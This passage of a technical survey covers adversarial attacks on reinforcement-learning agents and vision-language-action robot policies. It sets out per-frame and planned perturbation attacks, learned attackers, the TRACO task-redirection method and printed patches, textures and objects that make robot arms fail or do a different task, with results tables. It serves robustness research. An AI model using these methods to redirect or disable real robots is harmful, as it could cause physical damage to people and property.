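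If the path has an edge 14 cm from its centre, two pushes in a row take the vehicle to 15 cm, and it falls off. When the two pushes come five steps apart, it never goes beyond 10.3 cm and stays on the path.

Robot arms can also recover from some errors but not others. A gripper that approaches a cup slightly off-centre can still line up with it. If it closes beside the cup, it may knock the cup out of reach, or the policy may go on to the placing movement with nothing in the gripper. The arm can then complete the task only if the cup is still reachable and the policy tries again.

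### Which frames to perturb, and how often

A tester has to decide whether to compute a new perturbation for each frame or reuse one universal perturbation, and whether to perturb every frame or only critical ones. A new perturbation for each frame requires control of the camera feed, while a universal one can be as simple as a printed patch.

In principle, more freedom can't weaken an attack, because an attacker who may change the perturbation at every frame can also keep it the same, and one who may perturb every frame can leave some unchanged. DP-Attacker's results mostly fit this: the robot's task success was usually equal or higher under fixed perturbations than under ones that changed at each frame. But most gradient attacks treat each frame separately and don't use this freedom well.

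Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested how often an attacker has to act. Their agent, trained with A3C, played Pong from greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, and they attacked it using FGSM with a budget of 0.001. They compared three schedules with an attack on every frame:

- **Every tenth frame, with clean frames in between.** This used about 125 perturbed frames per game and was not very effective.
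- **A new perturbation every tenth frame, reused on the frames in between.** This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame.
- **Only frames on which the agent's value estimate exceeds 1.4.** This used about 120 perturbed frames and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame.

Reuse probably works because neighbouring frames look alike. It cuts the computation by 90%, which would let a slower attack keep up with a moving robot, but the attacker still has to alter every frame. The third schedule alters only the frames where the value estimate, the agent's prediction of future reward, is high. This estimate rises when the agent is about to score, so the attack falls on the moments that decide the game. Kos and Song tested only one game and showed the results as plots, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The method also needs access to the agent's value function.

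High value is only a rough sign that an error will matter, and so is the strong preference for one action that triggers Lin and colleagues' timed attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' critical point attack instead predicts the consequences, using a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, it predicts where every sequence of N forced actions would lead after M steps and compares each result with the predicted outcome without an attack. It acts only if the difference exceeds a threshold.

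For the driving simulator TORCS, the difference is in the car's distance from the centre of the road. In one example, the attack did nothing at step 36 because no forced action would have caused much harm. At step 64, it found a forced action that would take the car far off-centre by step 67.

The attack needed only one perturbed step in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout, while the timed attack perturbed 25% of steps. However, the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. Pong has six actions, so there are 36 sequences of two steps but more than 60 million of ten. The tester must also define what counts as damage for each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried using predicted reward, but the predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. Their second method, the antagonist attack, avoids both problems by training a network to choose when to attack and which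 action to force, using only the agent's reward. It needed fewer than five steps on four simulated control tasks.

### The attacker as a second policy

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives these attacks a common mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards R, transition probabilities p, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The adversarial version adds, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations the attacker may substitute for s. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, B(s) contains every input within ε of the true one.

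At each step, the attacker replaces s with some s̃ from B(s). The policy π reacts to s̃, but the world continues from s. For a fixed policy, the expected reward under the strongest possible attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the inner sum covers the possible next states s′. The V(s′) on the right is the value of the next state *if the attack continues*. A per-frame attack either ignores the future or evaluates it as if the attack were about to stop.

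This equation has the same structure as the one for an optimal agent. The strongest attacker is therefore a policy whose actions are false observations and whose reward is the negative of the agent's reward. For a small problem, applying the equation repeatedly to an initial guess converges to the exact worst case.

The paper also proves that the loss in value is at most 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, times the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 19,802. But no attack can lower the value by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%. For a less stable policy, the tester has to search for the worst case.

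Agents without neural networks can also have this weakness. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid world exactly, using a table instead of a network. Without an attack, the agent always reached its target. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one square made it walk into a trap repeatedly.

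### A worked example with two decisions

A delivery robot comes to a fork. The long way round is safe and earns 6. The other route crosses a bridge, where going straight earns 10 and swerving earns −10. The robot's policy takes the bridge with probability 0.6 and, once there, goes straight with probability 0.9. An attacker can shift either probability by up to 0.4 within the budget.

On the bridge, the attacker lowers the probability of going straight to 0.5, which cuts the expected reward there from 8 to 0. At the fork, the bridge is the better choice without an attack, with an expected reward of 8 against 6 for the other route. A per-frame attack that makes the best action less likely therefore steers the robot away from the bridge. An attacker who plans ahead steers the robot onto the bridge, knowing that the attack there will cut the expected reward to 0.

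| Attack | Probability of taking the bridge | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Per-frame, at both decisions | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| On the bridge only | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Planned over both decisions | 1.0 | 0 |

The per-frame attack does less harm than not attacking at the fork, because it keeps the robot away from the place where it is most vulnerable. A stronger optimiser such as APGD would not help, since the attack already shifts both probabilities as far as it can.

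The example adapts a proof from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which shows that four common per-frame goals can all miss the strongest attack: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, minimising the expected Q-value, and moving the action probabilities as far as possible from their clean values. Minimising the expected Q-value fails at the fork because Q-values are calculated for a future without attacks, in which the bridge is still worth 8. The last goal doesn't favour either direction, because both shift the probability by 0.4.

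### Learned attackers against per-frame gradients

The strongest attacker is a policy, so an attacker can be trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues train a network that takes the agent's true state and outputs a perturbation, which they clip to the budget. The agent acts on the perturbed state, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward. This method needs no gradients from the agent, so it also works as a black-box attack.

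Sun, Zheng and colleagues call this attack SA-RL. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also built a training method around it, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which takes turns improving the agent and the attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that this doubles the number of training steps.

SA-RL has to find a good value for every input by trial and error, which is very hard for images. With PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), Sun, Zheng and colleagues split the work in two and use the agent's weights:

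1. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the state and decides what the agent should do next.
2. An "actor" uses the input gradient to find a perturbation within the budget that makes the agent do it. It needs no training, and in the experiments it was a single FGSM step.

For an Atari agent, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting 28,224 pixel values.

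The two papers tested their attackers on the same simulated robots, which earn most of their reward by moving forwards. The table shows average reward over 50 episodes. Maximal action difference is a many-step gradient attack that moves the action as far as possible. Robust Sarsa, also a many-step gradient attack, uses a separately trained Q-function to look for the action with the lowest long-term value.

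| Robot (state values) | Budget | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker (17) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (111) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both learned attackers beat both per-frame attacks on every robot. Robust Sarsa typically stopped the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, while the learned attackers made them run backwards. PA-AD's largest advantage over SA-RL was on Ant, which has the most state values to perturb. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD did worse than SA-RL even though its best possible attack is provably the strongest, so training evidently did not find that attack. The comparison somewhat favors PA-AD, since its figures come from the strongest of 50 trained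 attackers and Robust Sarsa's come from the best of 30 trained Q-functions.

On Atari games, the director matters more. These results are for DQN agents, averaged over 1,000 games:

| Game | Budget | No attack | FGSM | Best per-frame attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
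| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL did little more damage than random noise, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. With one gradient step per frame, PA-AD reached the lowest possible score in Pong and RoadRunner, beating per-frame attacks that included several with ten steps. Planning helped more than a better search on each frame in those games, but it added little in Freeway and Seaquest. As in the earliest Atari attacks, perturbations this small would disappear when a camera rounds its pixel values.

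Learned attackers need many rollouts. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained the director on 5 million frames for each DQN agent. On a VLA, at the 0.06 seconds per gradient assumed earlier, the gradients alone would take about three and a half days. *SABER* applies the idea to VLAs but avoids gradients and images. Its attacker edits the user's instruction and earns a reward based on the whole rollout, minus a penalty for conspicuous edits.

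### Choosing perturbations by model checking

Reward is an imprecise measure of harm. A taxi that never picks up its passenger may earn a similar reward to one that drives around with the passenger forever, but an attacker might want specifically the second outcome. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) showed how to aim an attack at such an outcome using a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an outcome from a complete description of a system.

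The taxi moves on a small grid with a limited fuel tank, and its state is a short list of whole numbers. The attack perturbs one of these numbers at every step. To choose the number, it applies FGSM to each one in turn, builds a model of everything the taxi could then do, and calculates how much the probability of the chosen outcome changes. It uses the number with the largest effect.

The model checker can also find the exact worst case. For each state, it collects every action that some allowed perturbation could cause, then finds the sequence of choices that makes the outcome most likely. The table shows the change in each outcome's probability:

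| Outcome | Number perturbed | Worst case | Attack on that number | FGSM on all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | "Done" value, by 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel | Fuel level, by 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | Obstacle position, by 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, by 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

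FGSM was good at causing collisions, which almost any wrong move can cause. It never caused the endless taxi ride, probably because the taxi must first do several things right, including picking up the passenger. Perturbing only a single chosen number disrupted less of the taxi's behaviour, but this attack fell well short of the worst case because it still used FGSM to decide how to change that number.

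Few other methods give an exact answer for a whole rollout. But this one needs a complete model of the environment that fits in memory, so testers can't use it on a robot with a camera.

### Why matching the recorded actions can fail

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues addressed the same problem for VLAs with TRACO ("task-redirection attacks via closed-loop optimization"). The attacker wants the robot to do a different task from the one the user requested. For each pair of tasks, a single perturbation has to work on every frame of every rollout.

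Earlier attacks of this kind are offline, meaning that the attacker optimises the perturbation without running the robot under attack. The attacker first records the robot doing the target task, then searches for a perturbation that makes the policy output the recorded actions on the recorded images, despite receiving the user's instruction.

Suppose the target task is to open a drawer, and in the recording the gripper stops directly above the handle and moves down. The perturbation is never perfect, so the attacked gripper may stop 3 cm to the left. It would then need to move right before moving down, or it would miss the handle. But the recording never contained this position, so the attack has no target action for it. In one scene, Ye and colleagues compared TRACO with three offline perturbations that matched the recorded actions more closely than TRACO did. All three failed when run on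 the robot, while TRACO succeeded.

Imitation learning has the same difficulty, because a robot trained on demonstrations makes small errors and reaches states that no demonstration covered. A standard remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has an expert give the correct action for each state it reaches. TRACO works similarly but changes the perturbation instead of the policy. It needs no outside expert, because the policy can already do the target task. TRACO runs it on the clean image and the attacker's instruction, and uses the resulting output as the new target.

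Each round of TRACO works as follows:

1. It runs the robot with the current perturbation and the user's instruction, and saves the clean image at each state.
2. It compares the gripper's position with a successful recording of the target task at fixed checkpoints. The last checkpoint before the gripper strays too far is the "frontier". The limit is 4 cm in LIBERO.
3. It asks the policy for new targets at the frontier and at the earlier checkpoints.
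4. It updates the perturbation with projected sign-gradient steps, the same steps as in targeted PGD, to bring the policy's outputs closer to these targets.
5. It runs the robot again. The search stops when every rollout completes the target task or the rounds run out, and it keeps the perturbation with the most successes.

The loss in step 4 is ½(F² + P²), where F is the average error at the frontier and P is the average error at the earlier checkpoints. The gradient of ½F² is F times the gradient of F, and the same holds for P, so each group's gradient is weighted by its current error. If F is 0.3 and P is 0.1, the frontier has three times the weight. If the update then spoils earlier behaviour, P rises and the earlier checkpoints gain weight.

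Whole-image perturbations had a budget of 8/255, a step size of 1/255 and up to 15 rounds of 30 steps. Patches covered about 3.5% of the image in LIBERO and had up to 10 rounds of 100 steps.

### How often TRACO redirected the robot

Ye and colleagues tested five VLAs in LIBERO. Four (PI, GR00T, FAST and OFT) come from StarVLA, an open codebase that combines vision-language models with different ways of generating actions. The fifth is LangForce. For each kind of perturbation, they used five pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user asks the robot to put the cream cheese in a bowl, and the attack makes it turn on the stove. They built each attack on ten arrangements of the scene ("seen" layouts) and also tested it on ten new ones ("unseen" layouts), five times each.

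The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task, first with the offline attack and then with TRACO. Each figure for a single model is based on 250 rollouts.

| Model | Whole image, seen | Whole image, unseen | Patch, seen | Patch, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8% → 89.2% | 45.6% → 79.6% | 56.0% → 69.6% | 54.0% → 67.2% |
| GR00T | 63.2% → 96.4% | 60.0% → 93.6% | 36.0% → 50.8% | 39.6% → 48.0% |
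| LangForce | 76.4% → 89.6% | 77.6% → 81.6% | 68.8% → 69.2% | 68.8% → 68.4% |
| FAST | 11.6% → 56.8% | 8.8% → 45.2% | 48.4% → 58.8% | 45.2% → 51.6% |
| OFT | 28.4% → 94.0% | 24.0% → 79.6% | 23.6% → 19.2% | 23.2% → 18.0% |
| Average | 46.9% → 85.2% | 43.2% → 75.9% | 46.6% → 53.5% | 46.2% → 50.6% |

Random noise almost never redirected the robot. With whole-image perturbations, a tester who ran only the offline attack would have ranked OFT among the hardest models to redirect, even though it was one of the easiest. TRACO's gains over the offline attack were much smaller with patches. It made no real difference on LangForce and did slightly worse on OFT.

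The sixth model, InstructVLA, was tested in SimplerEnv with patches, on five more pairs of tasks and in five seen and five unseen layouts. The offline attack that matches both the written plan and the actions redirected the robot in 64.0% of rollouts on seen layouts, and in 72.8% with TRACO. On unseen layouts, TRACO raised its success rate from 44.0% to 53.6%. TRACO added little to an attack that matched only the actions. That attack's success rate rose from 8.8% to 12.8% on seen layouts but fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on unseen ones, a drop of three rollouts out of 125.

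Tests on PI separate the effects of TRACO's two main ideas. These are success rates for whole-image perturbations:

| Version | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 43.6% | 35.2% |
| Targets rebuilt each round, random checkpoints | 58.4% | 54.8% |
| Targets rebuilt each round, frontier and earlier checkpoints | 89.2% | 79.6% |

Choosing the right checkpoints helped more than rebuilding the targets. With random checkpoints, the attacked robot got further than in the previous round 27.5% of the time and got less far 21.9% of the time. These setbacks happened because an update that fixes a late movement can spoil an early one. With the frontier method, the figures were 61.6% and 7.7%. For patches, however, rebuilding the targets accounted for most of the gain.

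DAgger keeps the states from every round, but this hurt the attack. When Ye and colleagues sampled from all past rounds instead of only the current one, the attack's success rate on seen layouts fell from 58.4% to 36.4%, lower than with fixed targets. They attribute this to older perturbations leading the robot to states that the current perturbation no longer reaches.

The real-robot test used a small SO-101 arm controlled by GR00T. The user's instruction was to pick up a toy bee, and the attack was meant to make the arm pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials when told to, and the watch in 14 of 15 when told to. With a printed TRACO patch on the wall, it picked up the watch instead of the bee in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the offline patch. If the two patches were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur about one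 time in four. The test shows that a printed patch can redirect a real arm, but it is weak evidence that TRACO's patch is better than the offline one.

### What the attacker still needs

TRACO ran the robot during its search but was still faster than the offline attack. For PI, it took about 89 minutes per pair of tasks on one GPU, including 39 minutes of rollouts, while the offline attack took about 396 minutes. The difference depends on the settings, because the offline attack always ran for 8,000 updates, while TRACO was limited to 450 and could stop early.

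An attacker also needs to know roughly what the user will say or, for some models, the exact wording. In LIBERO, rewording the instruction barely affected TRACO's whole-image perturbations, which still succeeded 81.2% of the time on seen layouts. On InstructVLA, rewording cut the patch's success rate from 72.8% to 19.6%.

The policy must also be able to do the target task from wherever the attack has taken the robot. If it can't recover from an awkward position, querying it there for a new target will give a poor one. TRACO also measures progress only by the gripper's position, so the search still records progress if the gripper misses an object and then follows the right path without it.

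## From pixels to objects in the scene

Unlike TRACO's whole-image perturbations, a printed patch or painted object needs no access to the camera feed. Anyone who can enter the room can put one in view, but the attacker can't control how it will look to the camera. The patch appears smaller as the camera moves away, slants as the camera turns, changes colour with the light and can be hidden by the gripper. It also has to work for the whole rollout, because the attacker can't change it between frames.

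### A limited region instead of a small budget

A change of 8/255 may not survive printing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made the first 3D-printed adversarial objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They allowed for printing errors of up to 0.15 in each colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38/255. Physical attacks therefore usually limit the region that can be changed instead of the size of the change, as in the patch formula earlier.

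The region also needs a position in the scene. Pasting the patch onto the same pixels in every frame simulates a sticker on the lens. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead treat their patch as a 25-centimetre square lying on the table. For each frame, they calculate where its corners fall in the views of the scene camera and the wrist camera, stretch the patch to fit, and draw it only where nothing in the scene is closer to the camera. The gripper and the objects can then hide parts of the patch, as they would on a real table.

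### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

A patch optimised for one view can fail in another. Suppose a patch has two squares whose brightness the attacker can change by c₁ and c₂, each between −1 and 1. Seen from the left, the patch pushes the robot's action off course by 3c₁ + c₂. Seen from the right, it pushes the action by 3c₁ − 2c₂. The robot fails if the push exceeds 1.5.

| Sticker optimised for | c₁ | c₂ | Push from the left | Push from the right |
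|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left view only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average of both views | 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The average gradient is (3, −0.5), so the search darkens the second square. The sticker becomes weaker from the left but now works from both sides.

This is expectation over transformation (EOT) again, applied to camera views instead of a policy's random noise. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced it, write x for the original object, x′ for the altered one, y* for the class the attacker wants and t for a random transformation. Their attack maximises

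E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets its weight, much as c does in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Since d compares the two objects after the transformation, it measures the change in the camera's view.

Athalye and colleagues randomly varied the camera distance, the object's rotation and position, the lighting, the camera noise and the printed colours. They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. In 100 photographs of each, the image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball an espresso 59% of the time. It labelled the turtle and the baseball correctly 2% and 10% of the time, respectively.

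Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work across a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. Even then, the attack is not guaranteed to work outside the range used in the search. A tester who varies the lighting during the search but not the camera height has no reason to expect the patch to work from a new height.

### Following the gradient onto a surface

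For a patch or texture, the tester needs the gradient with respect to the colours on the object, but backpropagation through the policy only gives the gradient with respect to the image pixels. A differentiable renderer draws the scene and records how each pixel depends on the surface colours, so the tester can extend backpropagation from the image to the object. The renderer doesn't need to differentiate the physics.

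For a fixed viewpoint and lighting, Athalye and colleagues write the image as Mx + b, where x lists the texture's colours, M gives the share of each texture colour in each image pixel, and b is the background. The gradient with respect to the texture is then Mᵀ times the gradient with respect to the image.

For example, a texture might have three squares. One image pixel shows an equal mix of the first two, another shows only the second, and the third square faces away from the camera. If the image gradient is 4 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, the texture gradient is 2 for the first square, 2 − 1 = 1 for the second, and 0 for the third. The attacker can learn how to colour the third square only from another viewpoint, which is a further reason to average over views.

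The full search is a loop:

1. Pick a batch of scenes, each with a random viewpoint, lighting and placement.
2. Render the current patch or texture into each image.
3. Run the policy, compute the loss, and backpropagate through the policy and the renderer to the surface colours.
4. Average the gradients and take a step.
5. Clip the colours to the valid range, and repeat.

The attack is still PGD, but the projection now keeps the colours valid rather than close to the original. Athalye and colleagues used PGD itself. Liu, Lin and colleagues took 8,000 steps with Adam, averaging each over ten tasks, and clipped the colours after every step.

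### Repainting a simulated house

In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to agents that moved through simulated houses to answer questions such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" The attack changed the textures of furniture and other objects along their route.

Such an agent answers questions using a series of views. The attack used gradients to find the three past views that most influenced the answer, then changed the textures of the objects visible in them. Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced the simulator's renderer with a differentiable one and averaged over five viewpoints around each object. They ran up to 60 gradient steps with momentum, limiting the change in the rendered image to 32/255. The table shows the share of questions that the main agent answered correctly, grouped by its starting distance from the target.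 MeshAdv is an earlier texture attack designed for still scenes.

| Attack | 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 44.2% | 39.9% |
| MeshAdv | 16.1% | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Repainting objects in the key views | 6.2% | 4.3% | 3.4% |

The repainted objects also fooled the agent in situations the search had not covered. In a separate test from 10 steps away, the agent's accuracy was 6.1% under the original conditions, 8.2% when it started somewhere else and 10.2% when it got a different question about the same object.

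A second version of the attack was designed to make the agent stop walking early. When the agent started 50 steps from its target, it finished 46% further from the target on average than without the attack.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. When the team loaded the repainted scenes into the simulator's original renderer, the attack still worked but was less effective. They suggest that JPEG compression of the textures and small differences between the renderers weakened it. An attack using printed objects would have to work despite a much larger change in appearance.

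### A natural-looking patch that stops the arm

Adversarial patches usually look like coloured noise, which a person might notice and remove. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DURA, an attack that keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture. DURA adds noise to a harmless picture, then uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove it in 200 steps. After each step, it pastes the current picture into a batch of camera images and computes the gradient of a targeted loss through the policy. It uses this gradient to change the picture slightly, pushing the policy's output towards the attacker's chosen action. Each step also pulls the picture back towards the original, which limits how strange the result can look.

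Han and colleagues call the share of failed tasks the "attack success rate", although DURA is a targeted attack. These are their average rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks, and both attacks had white-box access. TMA is the targeted patch attack from the earlier OpenVLA study.

| Condition | OpenVLA, tasks failed | π0-FAST, tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
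| TMA | 99.8% | 58.0% |
| DURA | 100% | 100% |

On OpenVLA, the optimised pattern therefore accounts for 60.5 of the 100 percentage points. The harmless patch apparently caused another 16, but that figure is less certain because the 23.5% may come from different rollouts than the 39.5%. It matches the clean result in the earlier OpenVLA study to the decimal. Older patches already made OpenVLA fail almost every time, so DURA's advantage on this policy is its appearance.

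Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot took the attacker's chosen action. With OpenVLA, it did so in 82% of steps on average with the DURA patch and 25% with no patch. They conclude that the optimised pattern, rather than the mere presence of a patch, caused the freezing. The comparison can't show that, because it didn't include a harmless patch.

The results labelled "physical" in Han and colleagues' work come from tests in the LIBERO simulator, using patches made with a version of OpenVLA trained on real camera images. They also tested a printed patch on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back, so a coincidental failure is unlikely. But they give no success rate over repeated trials and describe no trial with a harmless print.

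### The effect of position

A patch can also do harm simply because of its position. Liu, Lin and colleagues put theirs directly beneath the object the robot had to pick up. They optimised it on the world-action model FastWAM, which completed 95.5% of LIBERO tasks without a patch. The table shows the share it completed with a patch.

| Patch | Beneath the object | Elsewhere on the table |
|---|---|---|
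| Random colours | 62.3% | – |
| Optimised, first loss | 35.3% | 76.0% to 85.3% |
| Optimised, second loss | 32.5% | 73.3% to 85.8% |

A patch of random colours beneath the object reduced task success more than an optimised patch elsewhere on the table. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the first optimised patch was no more effective than random colours. FastWAM completed 58% of tasks with the optimised patch and 55% with the random one. A tester who compares an optimised patch only with an empty table would wrongly attribute the whole drop in success to the gradient optimisation.

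The attacker can also choose what goes wrong by moving the patches. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu, Lin and colleagues shifted the same patches from beneath the first object to beneath the second. FastWAM then failed 119 of 120 rollouts, 111 of them after it had finished with the first object. The researchers had not specified in their search which object the robot should mishandle.

### Textures on the objects themselves

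*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repaints the object that the robot handles. LIBERO draws its scenes with MuJoCo, which provides no gradient for an object's colours. Tex3D therefore uses MuJoCo to draw the background and a differentiable renderer, Nvdiffrast, to draw the object. At every step, it copies the object's position, the camera settings and the lighting from MuJoCo and pastes the rendered object into the scene.

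The attack works best when the two renderers match in lighting and geometry. On OpenVLA, the full method made 88.1% of tasks fail. This fell to 76.8% without matched lighting and to 65.8% without matched geometry. Rendering the whole scene in Nvdiffrast was slightly less effective and took more than three times as long per step. When the policy was tested on ordinary objects drawn with the combined renderers, its failure rate rose by at most 1.2 percentage points, so rendering errors explain little of the attack's effect.

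Tex3D also gives more weight to frames where the scene changes quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. Treating all frames equally lowered the failure rate to 82.1%.

| Policy | Ordinary texture | Random noise on the texture | Tex3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
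| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

These are task failure rates for the untargeted attack. Random noise raised them by at most 7 points, so the optimisation causes nearly all of the damage. A familiar object in odd colours seems to disturb a policy less than a new object on the table.

A targeted version of the attack is designed to steer the gripper towards a different object or place. It caused slightly more failures than the untargeted attack on all four policies, and the actions stayed close to the attacker's targets. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the gripper reached the false destination.

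In a comparison with Tex3D, a flat patch from the earlier OpenVLA study made every task fail under the conditions it was made for, but only 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. Tex3D's failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across changes in camera angle, object rotation and object position. A test from a single viewpoint would therefore have ranked the flat patch higher.

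### A textured ball in the workspace

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a patterned sphere with a three-centimetre radius to the scene, which they call a universal adversarial object. They tested it on π0 and RDT, a 1.2-billion-parameter diffusion policy, in 13 simulated two-arm tasks.

The attack is black-box. Yang and colleagues write that the gradients inside such models are inaccessible, although other teams have computed them for π0, so they estimated the gradient. At each iteration, they shifted all 49,152 texture values up or down at random, ran the robot, reversed the shifts and ran it again. The difference in loss between the two runs gave a rough direction for the next step. An attacker with exact gradients and the same sphere might do more damage.

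Yang and colleagues report that the sphere reduced success by 31.2% to 39.9%. These are percentage points. The table gives averages over the 13 tasks, calculated from the individual task results. (The average success rates printed in the paper differ by up to 2.4 points.)

| Policy and scene | Success without the sphere | Success with the sphere | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
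| RDT, clear table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, cluttered scene | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, clear table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, cluttered scene | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The sphere eliminated about half of the successes on a clear table and almost all of those in cluttered scenes with varied lighting, although the drops in points were similar. When only one of the three cameras could see the sphere, the drop was 14 to 19 points.

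Yang and colleagues do not report a test with a plain sphere. Given what random colours did to FastWAM, some of the drop could come from having any unfamiliar object on the table.

### What the laboratory trials leave open

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the designers of UADA, report the strongest repeated real-robot result in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They optimised a patch using only the first few dozen frames of a task, since an attacker may not see the rest in advance. Their attack uses OpenVLA's internal attention values as well as its actions. They then printed the patch and mounted it facing an overhead camera.

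| Attack | Real robot | Tasks | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DURA | Franka arm, one camera | 1 | Not stated | The arm stops while the patch is in view |
| Universal object | Two-armed Aloha | 5 | Not stated | Success falls from 43.2% to 17.6% (RDT) and from 60.2% to 28.4% (π0) |
| Tex3D | Franka arm, one camera | Pick-and-place tasks | 100 per task | 66.8% to 67.6% of tasks fail |
| Patch from early frames | ROKAE arm, one overhead camera | 2 | 50 per task and condition | Success falls from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |

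Attacks often do less damage on real robots than in simulation. In the Franka trials by Chen and colleagues, the flat patch made 40.8% to 50.8% of tasks fail, or 49.8% to 56.6% when they optimised it with EOT, which averages over transformations. In simulation, the patch's failure rate was 100%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes part of the gap to the robot itself, whose path smoothing and spare mechanical freedom can absorb some wrong commands.

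A smaller drop in success can also reflect a robot that succeeded less often to begin with. Yang and colleagues report that their sphere kept 81% to 82% of its simulated effect, meaning success fell by about four fifths as many percentage points in the laboratory as on the simulated clear table. But the real robots also succeeded less often without the sphere, and the share of successes lost was slightly larger in the laboratory than in simulation. On the five tasks tested, RDT lost 59% of its successes in the laboratory and 54% in simulation, while π0 lost 53% in the laboratory and 51% in simulation.

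The trials cover a narrow range of conditions, since all four use robot arms on tabletop tasks and three rely on a single camera. Wang and colleagues kept the patch turned towards the camera, which removed much of the variation that EOT is meant to handle. None of the results include counts of collisions or breaches of a speed or distance limit, so they show that the robots failed but not whether they became dangerous.

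The most useful addition would be a test with a harmless printed patch of the same size in the same place. If that patch lowered the ROKAE arm's success rate as much as random colours lowered FastWAM's, it would account for about 33 of the 60 points lost on the first task. With 50 trials per condition, success rates of 12% with the optimised patch and 30% with the harmless one would differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 16. With ten trials per condition, the margin would be about 35 points, too wide to distinguish the effects of the two patches.

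## What the numbers show, and what they say about attackers without the weights

Most studies reduce an attack's results to one percentage. Its meaning depends on what the testers counted, how often the robot would have failed without the attack, and whether the attacker had the policy's weights. Most attackers in these studies had them, but many real attackers would not.

### Lost reward and failed tasks

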